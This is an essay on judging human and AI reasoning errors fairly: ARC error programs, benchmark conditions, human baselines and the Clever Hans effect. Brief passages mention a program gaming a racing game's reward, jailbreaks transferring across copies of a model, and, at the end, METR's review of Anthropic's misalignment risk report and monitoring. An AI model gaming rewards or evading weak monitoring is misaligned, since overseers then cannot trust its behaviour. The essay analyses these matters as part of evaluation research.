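The most direct comparison of errors is *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, by LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026). They used puzzles from a collection called ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They took wrong answers from people and two models and searched for a short program that would produce each one, starting from a program for the correct rule and changing a few lines.

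This worked for about half of the people's errors and about half of the models', and the programs for the two had a lot in common. People and models tended to use a rule simpler than the right one, and some of their rules fitted only some of the examples. For instance, where the right rule was to colour the odd shape red, many people coloured the shape furthest to the right, which worked for the first two examples but not the third. Picking out the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of mistake for both. It accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method captured and between 43% and 64% of the models' errors, depending on the model and how long it reasoned.

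But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. A correlation of 1 would mean that both found the same puzzles hard, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations between people and models were only 0.30 to 0.34, while those between the models were 0.49 to 0.82. The method may also overstate the similarity, since it only covers rules close to the correct one. The half of the errors it couldn't explain might be much less alike.

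So the parity argument's premise holds fairly well for the kinds of errors but poorly for which tasks they occur on. This matters because one of the best objections to the dialogue is about difficulty inversion, where a model succeeds at a task people find hard but fails at one they find easy. A commenter argued that a person who solves the hard version of a problem will also solve the easy version, so a model that solves only the hard one can't have the skill at all and must be matching patterns.

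The usual reply is that "hard" here means hard for people. People can make sense of a crowded street in a fraction of a second, yet they see grey dots that aren't there when they look at a plain grid of black squares. Another commenter gave the example of noughts and crosses in five dimensions. The rules are simple and the board has only 243 positions, fewer than a Go board, but people find it very hard to think about. A mind that found it easy might expect anyone who struggled with it to be unable to play Go.

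Letter-counting is the clearest case of this on the model side. Before a model receives text, software cuts it into tokens and gives each one a number, so "blueberry" may arrive as one or two numbers with no letters. The model has to have learned the word's spelling, much as someone who had only heard "phlegm" would have to learn about the g. Models that can run a short program to count the letters avoid the problem, and users reported by late 2025 that the leading models were getting such questions right anyway. Tokenisation doesn't explain the car wash, though, or why a model would state a wrong count so confidently.

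Alexander's mix-up with the text bubbles in every screenshot doesn't quite answer the objection either, for the reason his reader gave. A better example came from a reader who got all the calculus right on a differential equations quiz and then wrote that one times two was three. People sometimes fail at the easy part of a hard problem. They usually call it a slip and can usually correct it when somebody points to the line.

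### Errors that survive reflection

The objection is stronger when the error persists after careful thought. Even Iblis, in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, says that anyone capable of stepping back sees at once that a mother can be a surgeon. If people fail only because they answer too quickly, while models fail after pages of reasoning, they fail in different ways.

More thought does help models a great deal. In the ARC study, GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of the puzzles at its lowest reasoning effort, 51% at the middle setting and 72% at the highest. People solve an estimated 60% on a single attempt. The model's errors were also harder to tell from human errors at the highest setting. One commenter on the dialogue took this sort of improvement as a sign that slow, deliberate thinking is fast thinking used differently, not a separate faculty that models lack.

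But reasoning doesn't help every time. A user who turned it on found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved the car wash question, while GPT-5.2 still answered "walk", even at high effort. A model can also state the decisive fact and then ignore it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose "walk". A person who had just said that the car must be there wouldn't normally walk. Wu and colleagues counted the wrong answers in which a model went along with an impossible plan, and found that 86% of the cases where GLM-5.1 recognised the trap ended this way.

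Some human errors also persist after reflection. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. The valid one was that she was more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembled a feminist more than a bank teller. About 65% preferred the invalid argument. Milgram's participants are a closer match for GLM-5.1. Many of them objected, sweated and trembled, but still pressed the next switch. Like GLM-5.1, they had been given a task that someone else expected them to finish, and they continued after identifying a problem with it.

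Models sometimes give strange answers even when they notice that a question makes no sense. When one reader gave GPT-5 a trick question about boots, its written reasoning showed that it had noticed the problem but attributed it to a typo and assumed the reader meant to ask about receiving two right boots. That assumption is reasonable with most users, though it hurts a model's performance on a test.

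### One model and many people

The people who won the olympiad and the people who got the question about bricks wrong were different people. A single model can do both, which a commenter thought was the real oddity.

Expertise only partly protects people from these mistakes. When Tversky and Kahneman put the two statements about Linda in a longer list, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science ranked them wrongly. In a more transparent version, only 36% of graduate students with statistical training made the mistake, so training helped once the comparison was obvious. Nobody has shown that olympiad winners often fail the bricks-and-feathers question, and I'd be surprised if they did.

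The car wash figures have the same problem. Ten runs of one model measure how consistent that model is, while one answer each from 10,000 people measures how many people get it right. The human score of 71.5% could mean that most people always get it right and the rest never do, or that everyone gets it wrong about three times in ten. Kimi K2.5 showed the second pattern, with five right answers in ten runs. People probably show more of the first. This matters to anyone relying on an answer, because you can learn which friend to ask about cars, but Kimi's answer varies from run to run.

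### Training data and lasting memory

Models also learn from far more text than people do. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Defenders of the models point out that evolution did some of the child's learning in advance and that children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. But a genome is far too small to store that much text, so people must still get more out of each sentence than models do.

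The more a model has read, the more likely it is that its reading included something close to the test question, and the weaker a correct answer is as evidence of how the model would do on a new problem. But needing to read so much doesn't show that the finished model lacks understanding, just as a slow student's many hours of practice don't show that the student never learned.

The other difference is that a model's network normally stops changing when training ends. The real Dwarkesh Patel emphasized this in a June 2025 essay, comparing it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next. A user can correct a model about the car wash and then see it make the same mistake in a new conversation. Some products keep notes from earlier conversations, which helps but doesn't replace practice.

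This argument doesn't show that language models lack understanding, since people with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories but can still follow a conversation and reason about it. It is a much stronger argument about usefulness, because a person who makes Adam's mistakes in the first week of a job will probably make fewer by the second year.

### Discoveries

Patel had asked why models made no discoveries, and in September 2025 there was little evidence against that premise. There was more in 2026. One AI proof, of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, did almost exactly what Patel had asked for. It used the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying prime numbers, to get round a difficulty in the usual approach.

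A commenter on the dialogue had chosen a much harder example, the Riemann hypothesis, as a problem that nobody could solve just by thinking faster. It is an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. On 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

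This shows that models can contribute to major discoveries. It doesn't show that speed alone was enough, since Alpöge guided the work and Claude had changed a good deal since 2025. A model that can prove a theorem may also still make the mistakes described above, such as telling someone to walk to the car wash. The proof gives no reason to expect otherwise, because the two tasks allow for error differently. Lean rejects a faulty proof even if it sounds persuasive, so a mathematician can let a model fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. Someone asking for everyday advice usually gets one answer and has to catch any mistake themselves.

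## What does a fair judgement of AI require?

Psychologists met this problem long before language models, because babies and animals can't explain what they know. Babies have poor control of their hands, so one who keeps dropping a favourite toy may still know that things fall. Psychologists therefore used a test that only required watching. They showed babies small puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them, so they had some idea of gravity.

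Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that machines deserve the same care. A machine can fail a test because it lacks the competence, or because something about the test kept the competence from showing. Most of Firestone's examples come from image recognition, where networks are known to mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the photo too small for a person to see. But the human eye loses fine detail that the network receives. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, it took more visible changes to fool them, and people who glimpsed the altered cat tended to call it a dog too.

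Experimenters can also test people under the same limitations as a machine. One network labelled a pattern of stripes and swirls "crossword puzzle", which no person would think of saying. But the network had to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from a similar list agreed with it more often than they would by chance.

Sometimes a difference remains even after the comparison is made fair. In the 1970s, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language, because the shape of chimpanzees' throats might have been all that kept them from talking. Nim learned some signs but never learned the grammar. The image-recognition networks of the 2010s also had a real weakness. They were very bad at telling whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close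 to chance after a million. Firestone looked for something unfair in the test, found nothing, and accepted the difference as real.

### The idealised human

A fair comparison also requires an accurate view of humans. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of our own "anthropofabulation". Critics of AI often mention a program that learned to drive a boat in endless circles in a racing game because this earned more points than finishing, and they conclude that it never understood the race. Buckner compares it with people playing *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player for a small reward each time. Nobody thinks these players misunderstood the game, and in both cases the designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

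Critics also complain that nobody can see why a network made a decision. Buckner replies that people aren't good at seeing why they make their own decisions. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people to choose something, secretly hand them a different item and ask why they picked it. Most people readily explain a choice they never made. Opacity therefore isn't a clear difference between networks and people, though networks are still just as hard to follow.

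Buckner deliberately left language out, but Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply similar ideas to LLMs. They point out that AI researchers often suspect a model of getting the right answer without competence, but rarely consider that a competent model might get the wrong answer. A test may demand something besides the skill it is meant to measure. For instance, researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can measure which one the model treats as more probable. Measuring often gives better results, because asking also tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar.

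They also object to dismissing a model's ability because its method isn't human. A model that has only memorised a long list of sums can't add, but one with a method that works for any numbers can, even if the method looks odd.

All this could be used to justify bad excuses for AI, like the ones God makes for Adam. But a good excuse leads to a prediction we can test. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that models did at least as well as the average person on letter puzzles, such as working out what happens to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting through the alphabet, which models did badly without running code. If that's right, models that can run code should do well on the shuffled puzzles, and if they don't, we should reject the excuse.

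### A result that changed

One dispute about grammar shows how much test conditions can matter. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2 on sentences with one clause inside another, checking whether each model gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The models almost never got the inner verb wrong in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red". But in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", they did worse than chance, tending to give "hold" the higher probability. In an earlier experiment in Italian, people also found the inner verb hard but did better than chance.

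However, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the people had received substantial training, with instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received none. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

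Giving the models examples was fair, because the people had received more help and the sentences are strange enough that anyone might need to learn what the experimenter wants. A test without examples for either side would also have been fair.

### Which people, and which model?

"Human performance" is unclear unless researchers say whose performance they measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. Under the standard, developers should also report what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the model's.

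Several tests from 2026 cover quite different tasks. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement in designing experiments, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests building AI agents for business tasks. The task in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares bots with professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

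| Test | People | Conditions | Human result used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | 24 researchers with experience of the subject | 4 to 16 hours of paid reading first; AI could write code but not design or interpret experiments | The best attempt at each task |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Two people per task | About four hours, with an AI assistant allowed | Each attempt separately |
| *TASTE* | Experienced safety researchers | They discussed disagreements and could then revise their scores | Estimated agreement among researchers |
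| Metaculus | Ten professional forecasters | Questions from May to August 2026 | The team's score |

In *AppSci-Bench*, the AI agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. This would be expected even if all three were equally good, since each would fail to come first two-thirds of the time. The people could also use Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agent, so the test compared a model with a person using that model. On the other hand, the agent's score was an average of three successful attempts, which leaves out any that failed. The result is useful to a company deciding whether to keep a person involved, but it doesn't show how people working without AI compare with the agent.

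The best model on *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. The test had only 92 pairs, so 60% is about 55 of them, a score that random guessing would match or beat about 4% of the time. Because several models were tested, the best score is even more likely to be partly luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. There is fairly good evidence that models were worse than researchers at this task, but only weak evidence that they could do it at all.

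The human figure also warrants caution. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which probably left out many hard cases. A model with better judgement than the experts would also lose marks for disagreeing with them. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The reader thought neither had enough to form a considered opinion.

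On Metaculus, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points. A tie with professionals is a much stronger result than a tie with ordinary people. But both sides were teams, so the result doesn't show that any single bot is as good as a professional. Organisers also need to choose the best bots by their results on other questions, because choosing the winners afterwards would reward luck.

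Which model was tested, and when, matters as much as which people it was compared with. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games from the makers of the ARC puzzles. R&D World reported that the best model scored 0.50% when the games were released, although people had shown that every game was solvable. Anyone could then have cited that score as proof of what AI couldn't do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

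The fair score depends on the comparison. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so 99.9% is probably the better figure to compare with human scores. The standard software is better for comparing models with each other.

It also matters whether somebody chose the example after seeing the answer. A critic who posts a screenshot of a failure should be able to say how many questions they tried and whether the model still gets that question wrong.

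### Checking successes

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was watching people's faces for the small, unconscious reaction they gave when he reached the right number.

Melanie Mitchell tells this story in Quanta Magazine's podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, recorded in July 2026. A chatbot user can do the same thing by asking "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and stopping at the right one. In the transcript, the model appears to correct itself, but it was the user who knew when to stop.

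Mitchell's modern example is an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still answer, apparently because the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies that use test scores to show regulatory compliance should have to disclose whether anyone checked for such leaks and when the test was last substantially updated. Forecasting contests largely avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the bots make their predictions.

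Selective examples can make a model look better than it is as easily as they can make it look worse. Mitchell recalls a program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas and produced hundreds of results. Nearly all of them were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Similarly, to know how good a model is at finding proofs, you need to know how many attempts it made and who chose the problem.

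Mitchell argues that we still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She wants researchers to:

- watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in fluent text
- doubt their hypotheses and run control experiments
- test new variations of a question
- look inside the systems
- separate competence from performance
- study failures and publish negative results

She also says that AI researchers seldom repeat each other's experiments, partly because computer scientists rarely learn experimental methods. She never had to take a course in them herself.

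Her criticism seems right, and it applies to bad news about AI as much as to good news. If our methods are poor, a confident claim that models can't reason is as doubtful as one that they can. The repeat of Apple's maths experiment, for example, found that much of the apparent failure came from clauses that weren't clearly irrelevant.

Judging AI fairly is difficult partly because "understanding" covers many things. Mitchell mentions a philosopher who distinguished 25 types. She has also found that a model can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when someone asks it about the story. It has understood in one sense and not in another, and arguing over which sense is real may not help much.

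### When different standards are fair

Treating people and models differently is a double standard only if there is no reason for the difference, and sometimes there is one. Buckner remarks that there may be good grounds to demand more of machines than of people. Many of those grounds concern whether we should rely on a system, which is a separate question from whether it understands. For example, people rely on thermometers, which understand nothing, but not on a brilliant colleague who lies.

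Readers of Alexander's dialogue argued about whether a model could moderate the blog's comments. One thought that a specially trained GPT-5 could agree with Alexander's decisions more than 95% of the time. Another objected that a moderator who was wrong about one comment in twenty would soon ban most of the regulars. If 20 of every 1,000 comments deserve removal, a moderator who is right 95% of the time would remove 19 of those 20, along with 49 harmless ones.

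The first reader explained that the model would only judge comments that somebody had already flagged, and doubted that another person trained to follow Alexander's judgement could do much better than 95%. Both readers were right about the job each had in mind. The standard depended on the job, so it would also apply to a human moderator who was wrong about one comment in twenty.

A better reason to ask more of a model than of a person is that copies of a model may all make the same mistakes. If two doctors each misread 5% of scans, and their mistakes are independent, both will misread only one scan in 400. If two copies of a model have that error rate and make identical mistakes, both will misread one scan in 20, and the second opinion adds nothing. Another company's model may help less than you would expect, since models in the ARC study were much more similar to each other than to people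 in which puzzles they failed. Human errors overlap too, as the Linda problem shows, but a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, whereas a con man has to start again with each victim.

We also have little experience of predicting how models will behave. When a person passes the bar exam, we can assume they have many abilities that the exam didn't test, such as basic awareness of the people around them. Mitchell warns against assuming the same about a model, because a job is more than a series of separate tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would soon do the work. Mitchell points out that ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. It is therefore fair to give the same exam result less weight when a model achieves it. By the same reasoning, we should hold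 a failure to count letters less against a model than against a person, because in a person it would suggest much wider problems.

This reason weakens as people gain experience with a model. A hospital that has checked a system on thousands of its own patients knows a lot about how far to trust it, whether or not anyone has settled what the system understands. But if nobody knows how the system reaches its answers, the hospital can't be sure they will stay accurate after it buys a new scanner. The company that makes the system may also replace the model, and then the hospital has to redo some of the checking.

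The case for a stricter standard is clearest when a developer says that its models are safe. The developer chooses to build the models and holds most of the evidence, while other people bear much of the risk. It is reasonable to ask the developer to justify that claim, just as a pilot has to pass tests before carrying passengers. Pointing out that humans also deceive each other wouldn't show that the models are safe.

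In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring test result is weak evidence if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too.

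METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a fair-minded outsider with only the published report would have judged the monitoring too generously.

A critic could set a standard like this too high for any developer to meet, as Iblis probably would. The remedy is to say in advance what evidence would be enough and to ask the same of every company. METR found the argument poor but still accepted that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason gets weaker as models improve, so on this question a more capable model needs a stronger safety case.
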